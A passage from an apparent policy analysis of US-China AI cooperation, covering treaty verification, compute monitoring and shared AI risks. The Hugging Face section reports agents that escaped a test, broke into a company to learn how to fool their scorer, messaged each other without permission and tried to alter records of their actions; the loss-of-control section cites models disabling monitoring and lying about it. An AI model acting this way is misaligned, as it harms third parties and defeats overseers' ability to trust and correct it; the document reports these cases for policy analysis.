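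The talks since 2024 have moved toward commitments, but only vague ones. In Lima and Shenzhen the presidents reached understandings about human control of military decisions, and the 2015 cyber agreement also came out of a summit. None of these was a treaty, which would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and none limits what American companies may build. R Street even lists a consensus on military AI among the proper goals of talks. It warns about a limit on AI development, which neither government has accepted so far, citing two older treaties.

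### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. R Street argues that this left the other signatories with navies organized around limits Japan no longer recognized.

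The ships support part of this. The United States began building the battleship *North Carolina* in October 1937, and Japan began *Yamato* about a week later. American designers had designed *North Carolina* to the old limit of 35,000 tons per ship, and *Yamato* was far heavier. The treaty had also barred the United States from strengthening its bases in Guam and the Philippines, which Japan attacked in 1941.

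But the treaty required two years' notice, so Japan's rivals had warning, and the limits applied until the end of 1936. The dates of the two battleships show that the Americans started no later than the Japanese. For much of the time the treaty was in force, Congress did not pay for all the ships the United States was allowed. It authorized a fleet of full treaty size only in March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice. American budgets therefore explain much of the shortage.

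Without a treaty, Japan could have built freely from 1922. But its navy already took nearly a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the limits partly because he thought Japan would lose a building race with the United States. The United States would have been stronger without the treaty if Congress had paid for such a race, but Japan would have gained if Congress had been as frugal as it was in the following decade. The treaty may have hurt Britain more, because British shipyards and gun makers lost capacity during the lean years. It is unproven that the treaty left the United States worse off than it would have been with no treaty.

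### The Biological Weapons Convention

R Street's example of secret cheating is stronger. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no routine inspections, and then built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Moscow didn't admit the program existed until 1992.

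The treaty had no way to check compliance and did not restrain a determined cheat, but it is hard to find a weapon that the United States gave up because of it. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the signing, because they added little to the American nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing. His decision would have passed the test that Senator Banks later proposed, since it served American interests even if Moscow cheated. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s and might well have continued without a treaty. The treaty's most likely harm was false reassurance, which may have made Western governments slower to suspect the Soviet program and prepare defenses.

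Without inspections, the Soviet side also misjudged its rival. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons program, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a program of their own until he visited their former sites in December 1991. A government that cannot check on its rival may cheat because it assumes the rival is cheating.

### Why checking worked for the INF Treaty

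In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. New ways of verifying missiles made such an agreement politically realistic, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative.

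Each government declared its missiles and sites. Inspectors from the other country checked the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles and made visits at short notice. Each side also kept a permanent team outside one factory in the other country. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans X-rayed containers leaving the gate. This protected Soviet secrets because the inspectors didn't have to tour the production lines.

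The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was easier to verify because its limit was zero. A single banned missile would prove a violation, so inspectors did not have to argue about totals. Missiles are also large, and few factories made them. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, which his predecessors had resisted for decades. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, also complaining that China had never been bound by it.

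Compliance is harder to verify for AI chips than for missiles because the same chip can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Banning the chips would be unreasonable, so a verifier has to find out how they are being used.

### What a verifier would need to know

R Street says AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and it is right that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do. Harack and colleagues propose counting and monitoring chips instead, because chips are physical objects and much easier to control than data or algorithms. Chip counts are only a rough measure of AI capability, as tonnage was of naval power.

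*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organization RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the developer produce its declared models in the way it claims? Do those models meet the agreed rules? Has the developer accounted for all the computing in its known data centers? Does anyone have hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips? A party that wants to cheat needs only one of these checks to be weak, so excellent records at declared sites are of little use if hidden sites are easy to run.

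No single method answers all four.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets at risk | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of data centers | contradictions with other evidence | whatever a government leaves out | location and size of military computing | yes, if governments agree |
| Chip tracking | chips that are missing from declared sites | smuggled chips and secret production | customer lists, factory output | partly |
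| Records of training runs | training that differs from what the developer declared | training on undeclared chips | models, data and code, if protections fail | small pilots only |
| On-site inspections | extra chips, tampering with monitors | past computing, other sites | building security, network layout | yes for equipment, no for computing |
| Satellite and energy data | large sites and heavy power use | small sites and what any site computes | few, since rivals already collect it | yes |
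| Whistleblowers and interviews | secret projects, false declarations | small projects with loyal staff | anything the staff know | yes, with uncertain results |

### Finding the data centers and chips

Verification would start with each government declaring its large data centers and the chips in them. A declaration proves little alone, but the other government can test it, and satellite images already make part of that testing possible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on what companies publish about their sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* adds heat and power consumption to the evidence a government can gather without its rival's permission. This evidence can expose a site that uses as much electricity as a city, but it cannot show whether the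 site is training a model or running a busy chatbot service.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. A secret site as powerful as 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would be hard to hide, but the paper does not rule one out with full confidence. Smuggling makes the records less reliable, and Washington would need Beijing's help to count the chips Huawei makes.

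Governments may also try to hide data centers in unusual places, such as under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build undersea data centers large enough to train frontier models, and that earlier work had not seriously investigated how to detect them.

### Checking what the chips did

A rule about training is harder to check, because the verifier has to learn what the chips computed without seeing the model, data or code. Harack and colleagues describe a way to do this:

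1. Equipment in the data center makes a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data that the chips use and exchange. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but if anyone changes the data later, the two will no longer match.
2. The developer sends the original data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both countries have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm the match and test whether the work followed the agreed rules.
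4. Both governments receive the result, but neither gets the other's data.

The developer might also save copies of the unfinished model at regular intervals. A verifier could then repeat the training between two copies and check that the result matches. Repeating all of the training would take too much computing power, so the verifier would pick segments at random. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments and the verifier checked 50 without error, it would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of finding at least one fake. Smaller violations would be much harder to catch. If the developer had falsified only 1% of the segments, the chance would fall to about 40%.

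The fingerprints could come from security features that some leading chips already have. But nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so each country would have to trust parts it could not inspect. New features would also take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. Separate devices attached to network cables could be simpler and easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues think developers might design and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, though they say the cost and time of doing this at scale are still unknown.

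Progress since that July 2025 report has been modest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a network device. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that records of training runs still need research and that no prototype exists of a system requiring both governments to approve a run before it starts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two small trials. In one, Amodo, a hardware company, is testing its tools on a rack of Nvidia H200s. In the other, a government-funded team at the startup Lucid Computing attacks monitored servers and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo sells its engineering skills in this field, so it has an interest in sounding hopeful, but skeptics should welcome a test designed to expose failures.

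Harack and colleagues conclude that rules on computing in data centers are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more guarded, and expect cheaters to be able to get around both the chip features and the separate devices until engineers make substantial progress. The two judgments are compatible because the five-year estimate also depends on governments doing the work. Neither supports signing a limit on training now in the hope that the tools will arrive in time.

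### Inspectors and insiders

Human inspectors would still have to confirm that the monitoring devices were in place and that nobody had tampered with them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work at nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible guide. Baker and colleagues also used one of the agency's frameworks as the starting point for their four questions.

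Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. Whether they expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are, so a large training project is more likely to be exposed than a small one. An American engineer who reported a secret project could turn to lawyers, newspapers and members of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would risk prison. American cheating would therefore probably leak sooner, which supports R Street's case. Washington would have to make up the difference with intelligence work, which can be effective, but its findings are hard to show to a third party without revealing sources.

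### Efficiency, small clusters and open weights

Any limit based on compute becomes less useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year. After five years it would take about 3,100. Verifiers would go from looking for a site that is hard to hide to looking for one that might fit in an ordinary warehouse. Governments could lower the limit each year, but they would have to monitor far more companies and universities.

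Baker and colleagues consider only computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They leave out smaller projects partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary users. Harack and colleagues assume a harder case, in which developers will be able to split training among many small data centers with little loss, and still think verification could work. But their scheme would have to cover the small sites too, which makes hidden ones a greater problem.

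Limits on research could slow the gains in efficiency. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and dangerous kinds of research. But a few people can work on an algorithm with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, but they do not yet amount to a working system.

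Once a developer has released an open-weight model, no inspector can find every copy or see how people use it. A secret project can also start from a strong open model and skip most of the training that verifiers would look for. An agreement that relied on monitoring large training runs would therefore have to restrict the release of the most capable models' weights. That would affect Chinese companies more than American ones, because so many leading Chinese models are open.

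### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a verified slowdown is Plan A, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends it through a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI better than the best people at everything) from 2030 to 2040.

In the story, Washington and Beijing declare their compute and pause new training runs by 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training resumes only after long negotiations, and companies must then publish their algorithms while keeping frontier model weights private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that inspectors from several countries would watch the research data centers, whose activity would be public. Other data centers would serve customers in private, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for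 training.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says the planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years and has recommended grants to organizations building it.

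The 1.5% estimate of hidden chips may be too low. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million chips and leaves roughly a million of them unaccounted for, which is 5%, while 1.5% would be only about 300,000. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast. If that held for a secret project, having 3.3 times the expected chips would make it about 1.8 times as fast and shrink a ten-year margin to less than six years. This is close to a worst case, because one government is unlikely to hold every missing chip.

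Former negotiators raise doubts that are less technical. Kimmel writes that Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain China, and that it hesitates to offer the openness that arms control depends on. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China to rate 12 topics for an AI dialogue. They saw a better than even chance of meaningful progress on only two: nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample is small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts, but these officials have taken part in more of these negotiations than the planners have.

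R Street's objection is about cheating, but Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points to a problem that perfect monitoring would not solve. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies American algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Kokotajlo wants companies in several countries to reach the frontier, so that no government controls all the best AI. The United States could therefore lose its lead under Plan A even if China kept every promise.

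A breakdown would also be dangerous. The plan allows the two countries to keep building data centers, and Kokotajlo estimates that a race resumed with 100 times as much compute might go ten times as fast. The planners would therefore put China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each country would destroy its own machines to keep its rival from capturing them. Friedman replies that such exposed machines could tempt a government to strike first during a false alarm. He also reports that the planners themselves give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening and, if it does, a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years.

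*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes computing visible to inspectors but has no procedure for deciding how to respond to what they see. Kokotajlo himself regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely.

### Which promises need checking

Each government can already check promises about things it can see. The United States could use satellites to check the very large data centers China declared, although this would not prove the list complete. Anyone can see whether a company has published the safety report it promised. Harack and colleagues also consider joint projects verifiable today, because members of a shared institution can see how it spends their money.

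Neither government can now reliably check a cap on training, a pause, or a rule about which models the other may run in secret, so R Street's objection is sound for these. How much a side would gain by cheating depends on how quickly the other noticed. If Washington found out within three months that China was training models during a joint pause, the United States would keep most of its lead, and its companies could start again at once, whereas a navy needs years to build a battleship. If Washington took a year to notice, the lead could be gone. Rules on AI in weapons are harder still to check, and Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of them even after five years of work. The Shenzhen understanding on military operations is also hard to verify.

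Some promises need little checking because breaking them brings no advantage. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and to guard powerful models against terrorists are of this kind, and both pass Banks's test. A promise to report accidents is slightly different, because a government can avoid embarrassment by staying silent. If China stayed silent, the United States would miss a warning, but it would have given up nothing by agreeing, as long as it kept up its own defenses.

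## Which dangers can neither country prevent alone?

Supporters of cooperation often answer doubts about Chinese promises by pointing to the dangers themselves. Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "no nation can manage this alone", as Roytburg reports. That claim is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. They can start in either country.
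3. Each country's precautions leave the other country's risk in place.
4. Contact between the two countries can reduce the risk that remains.

A country that tests its AI models before release makes only its own systems safer, but it can also protect itself against harm from anywhere, including the other country, by repairing flawed software or preparing vaccines. The shared-risk argument for cooperation is therefore strongest for dangers that are hard to defend against once they have started.

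The premises fit some dangers better than others.

| Danger | Does it cross borders? | Can it start in either country? | What one country cannot prevent | What contact could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed cyberattack | yes | yes | attacks by models from the other country, if they get past its defenses | warnings, and information about who was responsible |
| Loss of control | probably | yes | a failure in a foreign laboratory | warning signs and testing methods, but no known cure |
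| Biological misuse by non-state groups | yes, if the disease is contagious | yes, and in third countries | misuse of foreign models and suppliers | common safeguards |
| Military escalation by mistake | yes | yes | the other government's misreading of events | an explanation before anyone retaliates |

### Claude Mythos and the software both countries use

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public. Anthropic said that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, many of them critical, and that every major operating system and web browser had some. People in both countries use much of this software, so a flaw that lets an attacker into a bank in Chicago may also let one into a bank in Shanghai.

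*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up from earlier frontier models. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. In three of ten attempts, it also took over an entire simulated company network, a 32-step task that no model had completed before. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version managed this in six of ten attempts a month later. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. But the network in the first tests had no active defenders or security monitoring, so those results show only what Mythos could do to a poorly protected company.

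In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. If Chinese models are about eight months behind, as Commerce Department analysts estimated in May, some could match the April version of Mythos around December 2026. That date is rough because the estimate covered general ability, and a model can be better or worse at hacking than at other work.

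Washington can restrict American models, but that would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a similar one. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and had previously directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities.

It is less clear whether contact between governments would help much. A software company that fixes a flaw can send the fix to customers in both countries without diplomacy. Both governments also want to keep some ability to attack. Imran Khalid's essay *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) cites a June report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Mythos for offensive operations. It also discusses a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group with suspected links to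 the Chinese state used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organizations. The two governments' common interest is therefore in stopping criminals and uncontrolled systems, and they are unlikely to give up their own attacks.

The United States and China have an economic interest in each other's cyber defenses. If a cyberattack shut down much of China's manufacturing, American companies would run out of parts even if they weren't attacked themselves. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two scholars who argue that such an attack would have worldwide effects similar to those of the Covid-19 pandemic.

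### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents carried out a large cyberattack that no person had ordered. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, without the safeguards it uses in public products. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

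The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI first said they had broken in to get the solutions. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that examined the records at OpenAI's request, later found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

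The known damage was limited. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, though ITPro reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, but OpenAI had found no wider harm to those services by late July.

It took longer to find out who was responsible:

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The attack reaches its peak. |
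| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it. |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the breach has affected its own data. |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert. |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it. |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly. |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

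The dates show why contact between governments may not clear up such incidents. If the victim had been a Chinese bank and Beijing had asked Washington on July 17 whether the attack was American, an official who checked with OpenAI would probably have received an honest denial and passed it on. Three days later the denial would have proved false, and Beijing might have taken it for a lie. Governments can share only what their companies know, so the value of an alert depends partly on how well those companies monitor their own systems.

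### Loss of control

The most thorough recent survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers to comment on it. The published list includes China but not the United States.

The survey uses "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to systems through which it could do harm. Researchers had already seen early signs of the ability in laboratory experiments, where models disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models had also become better at recognizing when they were being tested, so tests might miss dangerous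 behavior. But Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. Some experts considered human extinction plausible in the future, while others expected that AI would never become so capable or that monitoring would catch the problem.

The survey's evidence ended before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they tended to lose track of longer ones. That part of the assessment was soon out of date, as the July intrusion showed when hundreds of agents worked together for days. The intrusion was still not a loss of control in the survey's sense, because Hugging Face stopped the attack and OpenAI shut down the prototype that had led it. But although OpenAI could have switched the agents off, for about a week it did not know what they had done.

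An uncontrolled system could cross a border by copying itself onto rented computers abroad. The models that Bengio and colleagues reviewed could not reliably do this, partly because they failed identity checks. If a future model could, each country's safety tests would offer little protection against a model that had escaped from a laboratory in the other.

This danger also gives the two governments their clearest common interest, since neither gains from a system that nobody controls. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* described it as a threat that no council member would choose. Some Chinese officials and Party writers have expressed similar fears.

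Talks are less useful here than the two countries' common interest suggests, because nobody has a dependable solution to share. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, warns in its *Preliminary Report* that safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology. When the panel released the report, Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

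American and Chinese engineers could still compare warning signs. OpenAI found that the behavior behind the July attack had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A Chinese laboratory could look for the same signs in its own records, but it could learn about them from OpenAI's published report without official talks. Talks would add most when a developer preferred to keep an accident quiet.

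### Biological misuse by non-state groups

A contagious disease could spread to both countries wherever someone released it, so a terrorist group that wanted to cause an epidemic would threaten both. Neither government would have an obvious reason to protect the group.

It is uncertain how much AI would help such a group. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Early experiments that compared people using AI with people using only the internet found little or no difference, though many were small. A later experiment found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks used as stand-ins for weapons work. Laws against weapons work make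 realistic tests hard to conduct. A novice would also still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill.

Someone seeking help with biological weapons could get it from either country's models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused such requests less reliably than American models did. American companies cannot fix that by making their own models refuse more often.

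Companies that make DNA to order present a similar problem. They can check whether a customer wants part of a dangerous pathogen, but if companies in only one country checked, an attacker could order from the other. An understanding between the two countries would remove that option, but an attacker could still order from a third country if suppliers there didn't check.

Specialized AI tools for biology extend the problem well beyond the United States and China. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing could therefore reduce this danger but would not come close to eliminating it.

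Even so, participants in unofficial talks consider it a promising subject. In the Brookings interview, Edelman discusses biological and cyber risks from AI as concerns the two countries share.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make it especially hard for one country to protect itself by regulating its own companies. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer cannot force them to install a correction. Bengio and colleagues estimated in their survey that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an American company that withholds a dangerous model gives defenders perhaps a year at most to prepare before anyone can download something similar.

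The most useful precautions must be taken before a model is released. Removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing later misuse as adding defenses after training, though it may also make the model worse at legitimate work. Washington cannot make Moonshot or DeepSeek do this, so it depends on Beijing or the companies. American companies, including Meta and OpenAI, also release open-weight models, so Beijing has the same problem with them.

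The July intrusion also produced the best recent argument for open weights. Delangue told the Security Council that when his team tried to defend Hugging Face with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open-weight Chinese model instead. He considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a greater risk. An attacker could have used the same Chinese model, but closed American models carried out this attack.

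To judge a model release, a government has to estimate its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. By that standard, each release may look acceptable because it is only slightly more capable than the last. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Military escalation by mistake

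Military escalation could begin by mistake if one government took an accident or a crime for an attack by the other and retaliated. The four premises fit this danger best, but the direct evidence for it is the weakest. No AI failure is publicly known to have brought American and Chinese forces close to a clash.

Several events since late 2025 make such a mistake easier to imagine. No human directed the July intrusion, and its source stayed unknown for days. If Chinese investigators had traced a similar attack on a power company to an American laboratory, they would have found an innocent explanation harder to believe because of reports that US intelligence was preparing a commercial model for offensive use. Because of the 2025 spying campaign, American investigators might likewise assume that Beijing was behind an attack by Chinese criminals or by an agent that had escaped from a Chinese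 company.

Neither government can solve this problem by being careful on its own. The United States could keep every American weapon and model under control and still suffer retaliation for something it had not done. Contact directly addresses this danger, which comes from what one government believes about the other. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not cover such a case, since a company's failed test is not a military decision. Khalid suggests that the two governments should agree on which civilian infrastructure is off limits and on what each should do when an autonomous system acts without orders from either.

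The main reason for doubt is that China refused to take some American calls during past confrontations. An explanation that arrives late or sounds false may do little good, and Beijing would have to believe it during a crisis that had damaged its trust.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A calculation with invented inputs shows how much may depend on where the danger comes from. Nobody knows the real figures. Suppose American AI systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and Chinese systems independently have the same chance. The chance that neither does so in a given year is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the chance that at least one does is 1.99%.

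If the United States halves its part, the joint risk falls to 1.495%. If China also halves its part, the joint risk falls to about 1%. The last column in the table below shows the further reduction from China's effort.

| Invented yearly risk | No new precautions | American part halved | Both parts halved | Added by China's precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 1%, China 1% | 1.99% | 1.495% | 1.00% | 0.50 points |
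| US 1.8%, China 0.2% | 2.00% | 1.10% | 1.00% | 0.10 points |
| US 0.2%, China 1.8% | 2.00% | 1.90% | 1.00% | 0.90 points |

Cooperation adds little if most of the danger comes from the United States, because Washington can achieve nearly everything through its own rules. Those rules achieve very little if most of the danger comes from China. If the two countries pose equal risks, the benefit of cooperation grows over time. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 14% if only the United States acted and 9.5% if both did.

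The table uses an assumption favorable to cooperation, that talks persuade China to halve its risk. If talks reduced China's risk by only a twentieth, from 1% to 0.95%, the joint risk after American precautions would fall from 1.495% to about 1.445%. China might also have taken the same precautions without talks, in which case the talks would not have lowered the risk.

The two risks are not fully independent either. For example, better security in California would reduce both if it kept a Chinese company from stealing a dangerous American model, which strengthens the case for acting at home. A published safety method could also reduce both.

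### How far speculative estimates can take the argument

A skeptic can object that any estimate of catastrophe is speculative. This is true for loss of control and biological attack, and experts disagree so widely that no single figure deserves much weight. The UN panel replies that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. That is a fair warning, but it could justify almost any precaution unless the drawbacks of acting also count.

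A cheap measure can be worth its cost even if it reduces a risk only slightly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a program of contact costs $20 million a year and could help prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. It would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000. To break even, a slowdown that cost $500 billion a year would have to lower the yearly chance of a $100 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a much stronger objection to a slowdown than to a small program of contact. The figure for contact leaves out any harm from leaked technology or lost leverage, which critics would want to include.

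The objection is out of date for cyberattacks. Mythos found real flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Damage on the scale of a pandemic is still speculative.

### The incidents were American

Khalid points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the Hugging Face breach or in an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a disused German website. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. On this evidence, the most urgent task is to make American companies monitor their own agents, which Congress could require without Beijing's cooperation.

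Supporters of cooperation can reply that the public record may exaggerate the American share of AI accidents. American companies have the most capable models, so they are likely to run into new problems first, and several have published detailed accounts of their failures. Chinese developers publish less about safety, so accidents there might never have become public.

The reply is reasonable, but missing reports are not evidence of accidents. As Chinese models catch up and Chinese companies give agents more freedom, China's share of the danger will probably grow. For now, domestic rules would do more to prevent another incident like the one in July. Washington would also have a stronger case for asking China to monitor its laboratories if American laboratories were already monitoring themselves well.

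### Shared danger, rival remedies

Two governments can fear the same outcome and still want incompatible measures against it. In Robles and DiMolfetta's *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (2026), Walkinshaw names water authorities as one target that both countries want to protect from rogue agents. He is probably right, but neither government can decide from that alone whether to restrict open-weight models, limit chip sales or slow down research.

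Each of those remedies would hurt some countries more than others. Restrictions on open weights would hurt the Chinese companies that use them to win customers abroad. Chip controls protect the American lead, and Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that governments must not use safety as a reason to deny others technology. A slowdown could give a permanent lead to whichever country was ahead when it began. Each government may sincerely want to avoid a disaster and still propose the remedy that hurts its rival more.

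The objection is weaker for measures that leave the balance between the two countries unchanged. A warning that an attack is spreading gives neither country a better model, and stopping terrorists from buying dangerous DNA does not affect which country leads in AI. The governments might still disagree about who should pay for these measures or how much to disclose.

### Defense at home

The United States can protect itself against many AI dangers without knowing where they will start. Software fixes, disease detection and better vaccines work against threats from China, American companies and third countries, and they do not depend on Chinese promises.

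Some defenses don't require cooperation between the two countries, and better encryption is one of them. On December 2, 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries that affect some of the encryption now in use, although the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, a separate threat. The operators can do that without China's help, and the new encryption will protect them against attackers in any country.

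But such defenses take time. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Hospitals and small companies may take just as long to replace old equipment, while a model that can attack that equipment could appear within months. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well most measures to make societies more resilient to AI would work. Industry-linked programs had committed only tens of millions of dollars to such measures.

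Domestic defense is probably a better investment than talks with China for stopping ordinary cyberattacks, and it is also important against epidemics. It is less promising against an uncontrolled AI system that can find new weaknesses faster than people repair them. It also cannot stop Beijing from blaming Washington for an attack that no American ordered.

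## Which kinds of cooperation stand up to the objections?

Some tasks need contact between the two governments, because better defenses at home would not let Beijing find out what an escaped American model was doing. The most direct evidence on which tasks are practical comes from Jay Kimmel, the former diplomat who now works on AI safety. Before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked two groups to rate 12 possible topics for official talks. One was made up of seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other of six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety.

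Each person scored every topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks. Among the former officials, only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software scored above 50% for feasibility. The people from unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

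The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- the risk that AI will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- nuclear risk

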